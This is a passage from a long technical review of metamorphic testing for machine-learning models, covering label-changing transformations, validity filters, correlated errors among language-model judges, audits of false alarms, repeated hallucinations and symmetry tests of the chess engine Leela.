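Counting changed pixels, or adding up the changes, does not meet this condition. The researchers show two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and the other with faint random noise added. By one common measure, both are equally far from the original. A limit large enough to allow the noise therefore also allows the pineapple, while a limit small enough to exclude the pineapple prevents the tester from checking whether the model ignores the noise.

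Their Lemma 4 shows that building an aligned distance measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof constructs each from the other. With an aligned measure, a classifier needs only one labelled example of each class, such as one image of each digit from 0 to 9. It gives a new image the label of the closest example. This label is correct because, by the definition of alignment, the closest example is the one from the image's own class. In the other direction, a perfect classifier yields an aligned measure if the distance between two inputs is defined as 0 when the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 when it does not.

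A tester with an aligned measure would not need metamorphic testing, because they could use ten labelled digits to label all the others and then check the model's outputs directly.

### Testers need only some safe transformations

Lemma 4 is about a measure that works for every pair of inputs, but metamorphic testing needs only some transformations that preserve the answer. For example, a tester can know that sin x = sin(π − x) without a general way to tell whether two angles have the same sine.

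Tramèr and colleagues used such transformations themselves. Before searching for similar digits, their program rotated the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and slanted or resized them. They assumed that these changes would preserve the labels, then had people check the candidates and discarded any whose labels had changed. They found that training networks to ignore rotations and shifts made them agree with people more often on the altered digits, but networks also trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

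Larger transformations can also usually preserve the correct answer. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) used an image generator to alter 50 photographs, exceeding the usual limit on the size of the change by 36% on average. People still classified 94% of them correctly. They classified only 70% correctly when the generator made images from scratch to fool the classifier, so a method that works well for altering existing images may be much less reliable for creating new ones.

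A transformation may preserve the correct answer only for certain inputs. Rotating an upright 6 by 20 degrees gives a slightly tilted 6, but doing this nine times turns it by 180 degrees and gives a 9. At least one of the nine rotations must therefore have changed the correct label or made the digit impossible to label. A tester can rotate digits that start roughly upright, but cannot assume that the results can safely be rotated again. Repeated paraphrasing has the same problem, because each paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly.

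Restricting a test to safe transformations also limits what it can find. Zheng and colleagues describe a tension between relations that are too strong, which cause false alarms, and relations that are too weak, which miss failures. A tester who rotates digits by no more than 20 degrees will get few false alarms but will not learn how the model handles a digit lying on its side.

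## Guarding against a changed answer

Testers can guard against a change in the correct answer by restricting the transformation, checking follow-up inputs before using them, or adding tests in which the answer should change. These safeguards take human time or exclude valid tests, and all of them miss some changed answers.

### Restricting the transformation

Some relations cause far more false alarms than others. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the experiments by Cho and colleagues, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester can check a sample of violations for each relation and drop the relations that most often cause false alarms. The remaining relations may still have exceptions, which are hard to list in advance even when the inputs follow a published specification.

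Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, had language models write relations for ten software libraries. The researchers checked all 3,475 relations by hand and judged 77.3% of them applicable. One was for Libyaml, an ordinary program (not a learned model) that reads files in the YAML text format. Under this relation, adding spaces, tabs and line breaks to the end of a file should not change what the program reads from it.

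The researchers ran this test for three hours on automatically generated files, and it raised 141 alarms, all from one comparison of text values. After studying the YAML specification, they concluded that Libyaml was right and the relation was wrong. In YAML, | and > introduce a block of text. If a file ends inside such a block without a final line break, the added blanks can become part of the text.

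The researchers gave ChatGPT the test, the explanation and one of the files that had raised an alarm, and asked it to repair the test. ChatGPT restricted the test to files that already end with a line break. Another three-hour run then raised 162 alarms. Unlike the earlier files, the ones responsible did not end in | or >, so the patch had probably removed that kind of false alarm and left others. YAML has further exceptions. For example, the symbol |+ makes a program keep every blank line at the end of a block, so the relation can fail there even if the file ends with a line break.

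The patch also narrows the test, which can no longer find a bug that affects only files without a final line break.

Qian and colleagues also used an automatic safeguard, discarding 4,379 test programs after trial runs, nearly all because they raised too many alarms. This removes relations that fail almost everywhere, but the whitespace relation failed rarely enough to be kept. Like DeepTest's filter, the rule could hide a learned model's most widespread failures.

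### Filters that flag unfamiliar images

Some filters for images use an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. If developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier under test, it learns to rebuild similar images well and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. The filter therefore rejects an image x if it differs too much from its reconstruction x̂:

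‖x − x̂‖² > t

SelfOracle and DAIV are two such filters, and they choose the threshold t differently. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the reconstruction errors of ordinary training images, then sets t so that only a chosen share of the errors, such as 1%, would exceed it. DAIV also needs a set of images from outside the task, such as pictures of clothing for a classifier of digits, and sets t to the value that best separates the two sets. DAIV's score uses both the mean and the spread that its decoder estimates for each pixel.

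Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared both filters with human judgement. They used five test-image generators and three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and objects in photographs. The generators altered images, such as a 5 or a pizza, until the classifier's answer changed. Riccio and Tonella then asked 220 people what the images showed, and let them answer that an image did not belong to the task. Two people judged each image, and the researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed.

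On average, the filters accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time about whether an image was valid. The second figure overstates how well the filters worked. People judged 19 of the handwritten-digit images invalid, and both filters accepted all 19. People could read the digit images that the filters rejected. Many of these images had slight noise in the background, which is completely black in the training images.

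On the photographs, both filters accepted every image, including six that people considered invalid. Their results still matched people's judgments 87% of the time, because most of the images were valid. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough small visual features to rebuild almost any picture.

### A valid image can have a new label

Even a perfect validity filter would miss many changed answers. A clear picture of a 1 is a valid image of a digit, but if the tester made it by altering a 5, the correct label has changed. DAIV and SelfOracle examine only the new image, so they cannot detect this.

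Riccio and Tonella measured how often the valid images kept their original label:

| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, through lighting and patches | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, through faint noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The list of numbers from which a generative model draws | 58% | 9% | 83% |
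| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of a digit | 93% | 9% | Not tested |

Sinvad shows the problem most clearly. Both filters accepted all of its house-number images, and people judged 90% of them valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. For the other 91%, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

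The study included only images on which the classifier's answer had changed, so these percentages do not give the label-change rate for all the images a program might generate. If a program turned a 5 into a 6 and the classifier still answered 5, the study left the image out. The photograph results also rest on few images, and Sinvad's 83% is five out of six.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of generative model on five tasks. They asked 364 people to classify the images instead of using automatic filters, because the filters don't check for label changes. Across all experiments, 1,177 of the images that had changed a classifier's answer were judged valid by people, but 543 of these (46%) no longer had the original label.

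The results varied by class, even for the same kind of model and the same collection of photographs. Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, kept the label in 65 of 70 valid images that started as pizzas, but in only 39 of 79 that started as teddy bears. Validating a generator on one class therefore doesn't show that it will keep the label for another.

Limiting the size of the change may not preserve the correct answer, because Lemma 4 rules out an easy distance measure that tracks it. Maryam and colleagues tried two starting step sizes, one ten times the other. Overall, 55% of valid images kept their label with the smaller step and 53% with the larger one. However, their search doubled the step whenever it stopped making progress, so a small starting step did not guarantee a small final change.

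### Language models that check a rewrite

Filters for text usually compare the rewrite with the original, so they can detect a change of meaning. One method relies on the idea that two texts mean the same thing if each follows from the other. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used a small language model to estimate the probability of entailment in each direction between a text x and its rewrite x′, and kept the lower figure:

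score(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x))

A check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning should test whether each sentence follows from the other. "The film was long" follows from "The film was long and dull", but dropping "and dull" may change the sentiment.

Chen and Besenk accepted rewrites that scored above 0.08, and people then judged whether a sample of rewrites had kept their labels:

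| | Label unchanged | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Filter rejected | 66 | 42 |

The filter reduced the label-change rate in this sample from 17.5% (52 of 297) to 5.3% (10 of 189). It also discarded 66 of the 245 good rewrites (27%).

The threshold of 0.08 is low. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This rewrite scored 0.65, although the addition arguably turns praise into criticism.

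In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people reviewed 1,072 pairs of questions that an automatic pipeline had accepted as equivalent. They agreed with it on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark, so about 2% to 3% of the accepted pairs were faulty. The review covered only accepted pairs, so it did not measure how many good paraphrases the pipeline had rejected.

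The language model that checked rewordings in *SECA* (2025) was more lenient than the human annotators. It accepted every rewording they considered equivalent, but the two annotators judged 23% and 32% of the rewordings it accepted to be faulty. These rewordings were designed to make a model give false answers and may be harder to check than ordinary paraphrases.

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a language model checking 2,400 paraphrases found five failures, or 0.2%. In one comparison, the model agreed with people on 94% of items. In another, it matched human ratings on a five-point scale 83% of the time, and most of the differences were small. Because the model disagreed with people on 6% of items in the first comparison, its results cannot establish that the true failure rate is as low as 0.2%.

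### When the checker and the tested model share mistakes

Suppose a paraphrase accidentally drops the word "not" and the checker misses it. If the tested model also misses the change, it gives the same answer twice and the test passes. Mistakes that the checker shares with the tested model are especially harmful because they hide the model's errors.

Even recent models often overlook negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 52% of the time. A model with this weakness may well miss a "not" that was lost or added in a rewrite, although checking a rewrite is a different task from answering a question.

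One response is to use several checkers. Faghih and colleagues tried a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if every language-model judge accepted it. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If two judges are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With p = 0.08, two judges would both be wrong on 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56. At that correlation, the second judge would catch fewer than half of the first judge's mistakes. The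 correlation may be different for paraphrase checking.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models.

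Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automatic judge, even when told to pay attention to negation.

Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so a filter that kept only the paraphrases they accepted would probably reject many good ones.

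### Human review

People can often tell that two questions have the same answer without knowing what it is. For example, someone who has never heard of gallium can see that "Who discovered gallium?" and "Which chemist discovered gallium?" ask for the same name. Their judgment is less reliable when small differences in wording matter to a specialist. A reviewer without medical training may not know whether replacing "chest pain" with "chest discomfort" could change the right advice.

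Reviewers also disagree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two people who judged each house number agreed only 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the generator. For the photographs Sinvad generated, they agreed half the time. Leaving out the disputed images gave the researchers clearer labels but also removed the images that were hardest to judge.

Judging images by hand can take considerable work. Riccio and Tonella needed two judgements for each of 1,080 images. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, reduced this work by sending people only the uncertain cases. Their software calculates 13 measures of similarity between an original image and its transformed version, and a classifier uses these to predict whether the transformation is acceptable. If the classifier's confidence is too low, a person decides, and the classifier learns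 from the answer.

They tested this on a public dataset and on photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial fog, rain and snow. Average accuracy was 97% in a comparison where people had checked 25% to 75% of each dataset in advance. The classifier's confident mistakes never reach a person, so reviewers would have to sample the automatically accepted pairs to find them.

Testers often review only the violations, because there are fewer of them. Cho and colleagues did this and found that 62% of the sampled violations were real errors. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of the others. This review removes false alarms, but it cannot find tests that passed when they should have failed.

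The earlier example of 1,000 pairs had 180 violations and 70 changed answers, 40 of which were among the violations. A person who reviewed every violation would find those 40 but miss the other 30 pairs, which are among the 820 passes even though each contains an error.

The tester could review a random sample of passes to estimate how many had a changed answer. If 4 out of 100 sampled passes did, the best estimate for all 820 would be about 33, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 to 81. The tester could combine this with the number of changed answers among the violations to estimate the label-change rate, and use it to correct the lower bound on errors.

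### Adding tests in which the answer should change

Checking follow-up inputs reduces the number of faulty invariance tests, but a model that ignores its input can still pass the valid ones. Testers can therefore pair each invariance test with a difference test. For example, they can ask a question, a paraphrase that should get the same answer, and a negation that should get a different one. The difference test does not prevent false alarms caused by faulty paraphrases.

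Yoon and colleagues' experiment shows that a difference test can detect an error without labels. Suppose a model answers "Barcelona" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?" A tester who knows nothing about Spain can tell that exactly one answer is wrong, because Barcelona either is the capital or isn't. The tester needs the label to find out which. Yoon and colleagues wanted to study failures on the negated question, so they used reference answers to select the cases where the model had answered the original question correctly.

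A changed answer can still be wrong. If the model answers "Barcelona" to the first question and "Madrid" to the second, it passes the difference test even though both answers are wrong. Yoon and colleagues also found that models tend to favour particular answers to negated questions. A model that habitually answers "Paris" to such questions would pass the test for Spain without using what it knows about Madrid, but fail it for France.

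A contrast set provides a stricter check. To make one, a person edits a test input slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes, and labels each version. The tester can then check that every output is right, not only that the outputs differ. If a task has two classes and the edit is known to change the correct answer, one label is enough for the pair, because the other version must belong to the other class. With more classes or open-ended answers, each version generally needs its own label. A team with a small labelling budget could write contrast sets for its most important inputs and use invariance and difference tests for the rest.

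## How label-free verdicts compare with labelled ones

Researchers can find out what metamorphic testing misses by running it on labelled data and comparing its verdicts with those based on the labels. Cho and colleagues did this on a large scale, using 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue.

### Half a million tests on labelled data

The study took inputs from four datasets: SQuAD2 (questions about a passage), SNLI (natural language inference problems), SST2 (sentences from film reviews), and Re-DocRED (how two people or things in a text are related). It tested a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. In all, it ran 561,267 test groups. The results are for an older generation of models, now far behind the best ones.

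The violation rate averaged 18% across the 36 relations, with a median of 15%. The rate was 12% for question answering, 17% for natural language inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for relation extraction (the Re-DocRED task). The rate varied less between models, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

Violation rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The models almost never broke the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A should not contradict C. They did worst when the researchers swapped two things in a one-way relation, such as a parent and a child, which should reverse the answer. Removing keywords, which should also change the answer, gave a rate of 39%.

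One relation repeated the same input and expected the same output, and the models violated it in 10% of groups. When the researchers inserted extra words instead, on the same four tasks and almost the same number of groups, the violation rate was 17%. Variation between runs may therefore account for more than half of the violations that word insertion appeared to cause, although Cho and colleagues concluded from their reruns that randomness was not a major concern.

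### What the labels revealed

For each group, the researchers compared the verdict of the relation with a check of the source output against its label:

| | Source output right | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The table's figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The source output was wrong in 37% of groups, and 10% of all groups had both a wrong source output and a violated relation. Metamorphic testing therefore flagged about 27% of the source errors that labels caught. The table averages the results for different relations, tasks and models. If every group counts equally, the share flagged is about 24%.

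These are shares of groups, not of inputs. Each input appeared in about 47 groups per model, so one relation may have revealed an error that another missed.

The results for each task show a more serious weakness. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages, so they could be off by a few points:

| Task | Source outputs wrong | Violations when source is wrong | Violations when source is right |
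|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Natural language inference | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 28% | 27% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 34% | 31% |

Within each task, the models violated relations almost as often when the source output was right as when it was wrong. A violation was therefore very weak evidence that the source output was wrong, because the error could just as well be in the follow-up output.

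One use that Cho and colleagues propose for violations is choosing which inputs people label. On these figures, inputs chosen for a single violation would contain hardly more source errors than inputs chosen at random. Inputs that violate many relations might be a better choice.

The labels were also imperfect, because Re-DocRED lists several possible relations for each input and the researchers picked one at random. A model that gave another correct relation could have been marked wrong, which probably explains part of the 87% error rate. Excluding relation extraction, metamorphic testing flagged only about 18% of the source errors.

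### The errors that labels missed

In 11% of groups, the relation was violated even though the source output was right. Cho and colleagues call this the most interesting case, because the fault is probably in the follow-up output, which they had not compared with a label. *LLMORPH* gives an example from GPT-4o. The model was asked which geological features glaciers form and told to use only the given text, which said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" after the researchers added random spaces.

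Some of these extra finds are false alarms. In the audit described below, the researchers judged 38% of the sampled violations to be false. If that rate held for all violations, false alarms would make up about 8 of the 21 percentage points in the bottom row of the first table. When every output in a group is right, the source output is right too, so false alarms of this kind all fall within the 11%. In the worst case, only about 3 of those 11 points would be real errors.

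Labels can also do more than the comparison suggests. If a transformation preserves the correct answer, the label for the source input is also the label for the follow-up, so a tester who has labels can check both outputs directly. In the cirque example, the transformation supplies a new input on which the model fails, and the label shows which output is wrong.

### How many violations were genuine

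Cho and colleagues audited 967 violations, three picked at random from each combination of model, task and relation. (The total is given as 937 in the paper's introduction.) They divided the violations among themselves and judged 62% to be genuine errors.

Faulty comparison of outputs was the second most common cause of false alarms, after faulty transformations, and occurred mainly in the two tasks with free-form answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms came from different ways of saying that the answer was unknown, and in relation extraction, 24% came from different but correct relations.

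The researchers sampled rare and common violations equally, so the 62% is not the share of all violations that were genuine. Swapping the two things in a one-way relation produced about 1,700 violations and combining two hypotheses in an inference problem produced about 30, but each contributed at most nine to the audit. The true share is below 62% if the relations that produce the most violations are also the least reliable, and above it if they are the most reliable.

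The small samples also limit what testers can conclude about a particular relation. Cho and colleagues recommend the swapping relation for its many violations and few false alarms, but they base that judgement on nine cases. They also warn that their similarity score may have counted valid answers under this relation as failures.

They also compiled false-alarm rates from 15 earlier studies of language software:

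| Task | Studies | Range of false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% to 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% to 38% |
| Recognizing names | 1 | 2% to 20% |
| Working out which words refer to the same thing | 1 | 0% |
| Various | 1 | 2% to 8% |

In 11 of the 15 earlier studies, even the highest rate was below the 38% average that Cho and colleagues found. The earlier studies mostly tested one task with relations designed for it, whereas Cho and colleagues deliberately tried relations on tasks they were not designed for, which may have raised their rate. Cho and colleagues still consider their results comparable with the earlier ones, and Terragni concludes that language models make the problem neither better nor worse, which is a fair reading for translation.

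### Transformations that follow the rules of logic

If faulty transformations cause most false alarms, one remedy is to use transformations that provably preserve the answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *LGMT* for reasoning problems, where the model must say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises.

The problems came from three public datasets that express each one both in English and in first-order logic, a formal language for statements built from terms such as "all", "some", "and" and "not". The researchers changed the logical version by a rule that cannot alter the answer, then had a language model translate the result into English. They wrote 20 relations of four kinds:

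| What changes | Example | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the premises | Repeat a premise | 16% |
| Form of a statement | "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird" | 25% |
| Names | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33% |
| Conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 34% |

When researchers replaced "car" with "vehicle" in the premise "My car has four wheels", the premise no longer implied that the speaker owned a car. A model that correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown" would have caused a false alarm, because the test expected the answer to stay the same.

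Zhou and colleagues sampled 3,091 test pairs from a pool of 76,298 and ran them on six models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest violation rate, at 20.8%. GPT-5.2 had 26.8%, and DeepSeek Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the highest, at 29.4%. These models are newer than the ones Cho and colleagues tested, but they also have successors.

To look for false alarms, the researchers drew 360 of the 4,613 violations at random. GPT-5.4 checked whether the English matched the logic and flagged 54 cases as doubtful. People examined those 54 and found four in which the translation had changed the meaning. The audit also found one case in which the software had misread the model's answer. These five false alarms give a rate of 1.4%, compared with 38% in the audit by Cho and colleagues.

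The true rate may be higher, because people checked only the cases GPT-5.4 had flagged. If GPT-5.4 missed a mistranslation in one in twenty of the other 306 cases, the rate would be about 5.6%, which would still be a large improvement. Much of that improvement probably comes from the task as well as the formal rules, since each problem has three possible answers, only one of them correct, and needs no similarity score. The method also requires inputs that someone can write in formal logic, which rules out most film reviews and customer complaints.

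Zhou and colleagues also compared the source outputs with labels. Their figures give the same four outcomes as the earlier study:

| Model | Relation holds, source right | Relation holds, source wrong | Violated, source right | Violated, source wrong | Source errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 16% | 17% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61% | 18% | 13% | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 22% | 13% | 12% | 36% |
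| DeepSeek Chat | 56% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 22% | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 57% | 14% | 16% | 14% | 50% |

The relations flagged between 29% and 50% of the source errors, compared with 21% for natural language inference, the most similar task in the earlier study. A violation was also better evidence that the source output was wrong than it had been in that study. GPT-5.2 violated the relation on 38% of the pairs whose source output was wrong and on 22% of those whose source output was right. Still, for every model except DeepSeek Reasoner, the relations missed most source errors because the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

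### When a better model breaks more relations

Terragni recommends that developers rerun their metamorphic tests whenever they change a model or its prompt, and watch for changes in the violation rate. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with different prompts show how this can mislead. The table gives DeepSeek Reasoner's results for three of them:

| Prompt | Source outputs right | Violation rate | Wrong both times, no violation |
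|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62% | 21% | 29% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 72% | 29% | 14% |
| Step by step, with worked examples | 82% | 20% | 10% |

Asking the model to reason step by step made it more accurate but raised its violation rate by nearly nine percentage points. With the simpler prompt, it had often given the same wrong answer to both versions of a problem, so the test missed the error. With the new prompt, it more often got at least one version right, and some of these missed errors became violations. A developer without labels could have concluded that the model had got worse and gone back to the less accurate prompt. Adding worked examples then reduced both the violations and the missed errors.

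The first and last prompts have almost the same violation rate, although the model was right 20 percentage points more often with the last. Accuracy can therefore change even when the violation rate stays steady.

### Counting changes from correct to wrong

When outputs disagree, labels can also show whether the transformation made the model's answer better or worse. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, counted the two kinds of change separately. The task was to read code describing a computer chip and write assertions, formal statements of what the chip must do. For example, if the code sets x to y when a is true, and otherwise sets x to z when b is true, the assertion for the second case must require x to equal z when b is true and a is false.

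Aditi tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, on 40 programs containing 295 such behaviours. Three transformations changed the code without changing its meaning: reversing the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replacing names with neutral ones such as id_000, and adding unnecessary parentheses. A program compared the logic of each assertion with a reference answer by trying every combination of true and false. Both models always chose the most probable next token, which should have minimised random variation.

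Renaming gave the most revealing result for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 128 | 31 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 76 |

Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7% after renaming, so a developer who looked only at the totals would have thought it harmless or even helpful. But the model failed on 31 (19.5%) of the 159 behaviours it had originally got right. A metamorphic test without labels would have detected the 91 changes between right and wrong, but could not have shown that about two thirds of them were improvements.

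Across both models and all three transformations, between 9.7% and 27.0% of the originally correct behaviours became wrong. Adding parentheses caused the most such errors in both models, although it should, if anything, make the logic easier to read. Aditi checked 30 of the errors by hand and found no scoring mistakes, though in two cases the model's only error was to merge several behaviours into one assertion, against instructions. The percentages are imprecise because only 40 programs were tested; the 95% confidence interval for the 19.5% figure runs from 8.8% to 30.6%.

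The logic study gives similar figures for larger models. Of the source problems that each model got right, between 17% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 22% (GPT-5.2) led to a violation. Since the correct answer had not changed, nearly all of these violations were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

Whether a change makes an output right or wrong matters most when developers are deciding whether to trust a system that already works. If a colleague's renaming breaks a correct assertion that a user relies on, an improvement elsewhere doesn't help that user. But counting losses requires a label for every source input, so the count supplements an ordinary labelled test rather than replacing it.

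### Errors that survive every rewording

The largest group of missed errors is wrong answers that the model repeats. Hallucinations are fluent statements from a language model that are false or unsupported, and only some of them vary between attempts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a medical exam question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B got it wrong. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version changed its answer, while the other always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An invariance test would flag the first version and pass the second, whose error is more likely to mislead a doctor.

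How common such errors are depends heavily on the questions. Ganesh and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 16 models, using several prompt formats for each question, and recorded how many questions ever got a different answer. Here are the results for GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Questions whose answer ever changed |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 20% | 23% |
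| Med-HALT (medical exams) | 29% | 52% |

On TruthfulQA, the model gave the same answer under every prompt for 77% of the questions. Its average accuracy was 20%, so it was consistently right on at most 20% of the questions and consistently wrong on at least 57%. Comparing answers across those prompts could not have detected these errors, which made up at least 71% of all its wrong answers on the benchmark. On Med-HALT, the same calculation shows that the model was consistently wrong on at least 19% of the questions, a much lower minimum. A tester who saw fewer disagreements on TruthfulQA might easily conclude that the model was more reliable there, although it was less accurate.

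*Too Consistent to Detect* measures how poorly a consistency check detects repeated errors. The researchers sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then tested semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. They scored it by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

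Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Most of the scores for self-consistent errors were worse than guessing. This is expected because these errors never vary, by definition, while some right answers do, so the method tends to rate the right answers as more likely to be wrong.

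That study repeated the same question, but a transformation can sometimes expose an error that repetition does not. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes a false answer that received a hallucination score of 0.1 out of 1 from SelfCheckGPT, a method based on repeated sampling, because most of the new samples agreed with it. The paper's own method, MetaQA, makes altered versions of the answer and asks the model to check each one as a separate claim. The model confirmed none of them, so the score was 1.0. The researchers chose this single example to motivate their method. It suggests that asking the model to check claims may expose more repeated errors than rewording the question does.

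Unanswerable questions are harder still. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B on 500 of them. The models often invented an answer and repeated it confidently. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the best consistency method scored 0.50 on the same scale, no better than guessing. Asking another language model to judge the answers raised the score only to 0.53.

On ordinary trivia questions, the best consistency method scored 0.81 for Llama, the smallest model, but only about 0.65 for the other two. Chauhan sees this as a sign that when larger models make errors, they more often repeat the same ones. But the pattern reversed on a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, where the method scored 0.67 for Llama and nearly 0.8 for the others. Larger models may know common facts well enough that most of their trivia errors are fixed misconceptions, but still guess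 about obscure subjects.

A second model can catch some repeated errors if it does not share them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Stronger models may share more of their errors. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had many consistent errors in common in the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova.

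## Testing systems whose answers nobody can label

People can be paid to label film reviews, but for some other tasks no expert knows the right answer. The best chess programs judge positions better than any grandmaster, so a grandmaster's opinion is a poor check on them. Counting a program's wins doesn't show which of its judgements were wrong. Forecasts about distant years and decisions about bail are hard to check for other reasons. Fluri and colleagues tested systems for all three tasks, mostly using relations that an amateur can verify.

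### Four relations for chess

The main chess experiments used Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. Its rating of a position estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, assuming both sides play perfectly.

If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result. The turn then passes to the opponent, so under the forced-move relation the new rating should be the old one with its sign reversed. The recommended-move relation extends this to positions where the player has a choice. A rating is already based on the best play, so only the sign should change after the move Leela recommends. A small drift is legitimate here because uncertainty shrinks as the game nears its end.

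Colour mirroring swaps White's and Black's positions, along with the turn and any castling rights. The player to move faces the same problem as before, so the rating should stay the same.

Board symmetry covers rotations and reflections. Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move the same way in every direction, so neither changes how they move. Pawns move only forwards, so a half turn would put a white pawn that is one step from becoming a queen six steps away, and the position would have a different value. Castling also breaks the symmetry, because it requires the king and rook to be on their original squares. The relation therefore holds only for positions without pawns or castling rights.

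Such positions are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random. For the other relations, they took 400,000 middle-game positions from a database of master games. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

| Relation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
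| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

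The figures for board symmetry are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers recorded the largest difference among several versions of each of those positions, which gives more chances for a large difference than comparing a single pair does.

### Stronger programs and directed search

Before rating a position, Leela explores possible continuations. The results above come from searches of 400 steps, or nodes. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold to 3,200 nodes, violations of the recommended-move relation fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. At that rate, halving the number of failures takes roughly two to four times as much search. As programs get stronger, testers who pick positions at random will have to examine more of them to find each failure.

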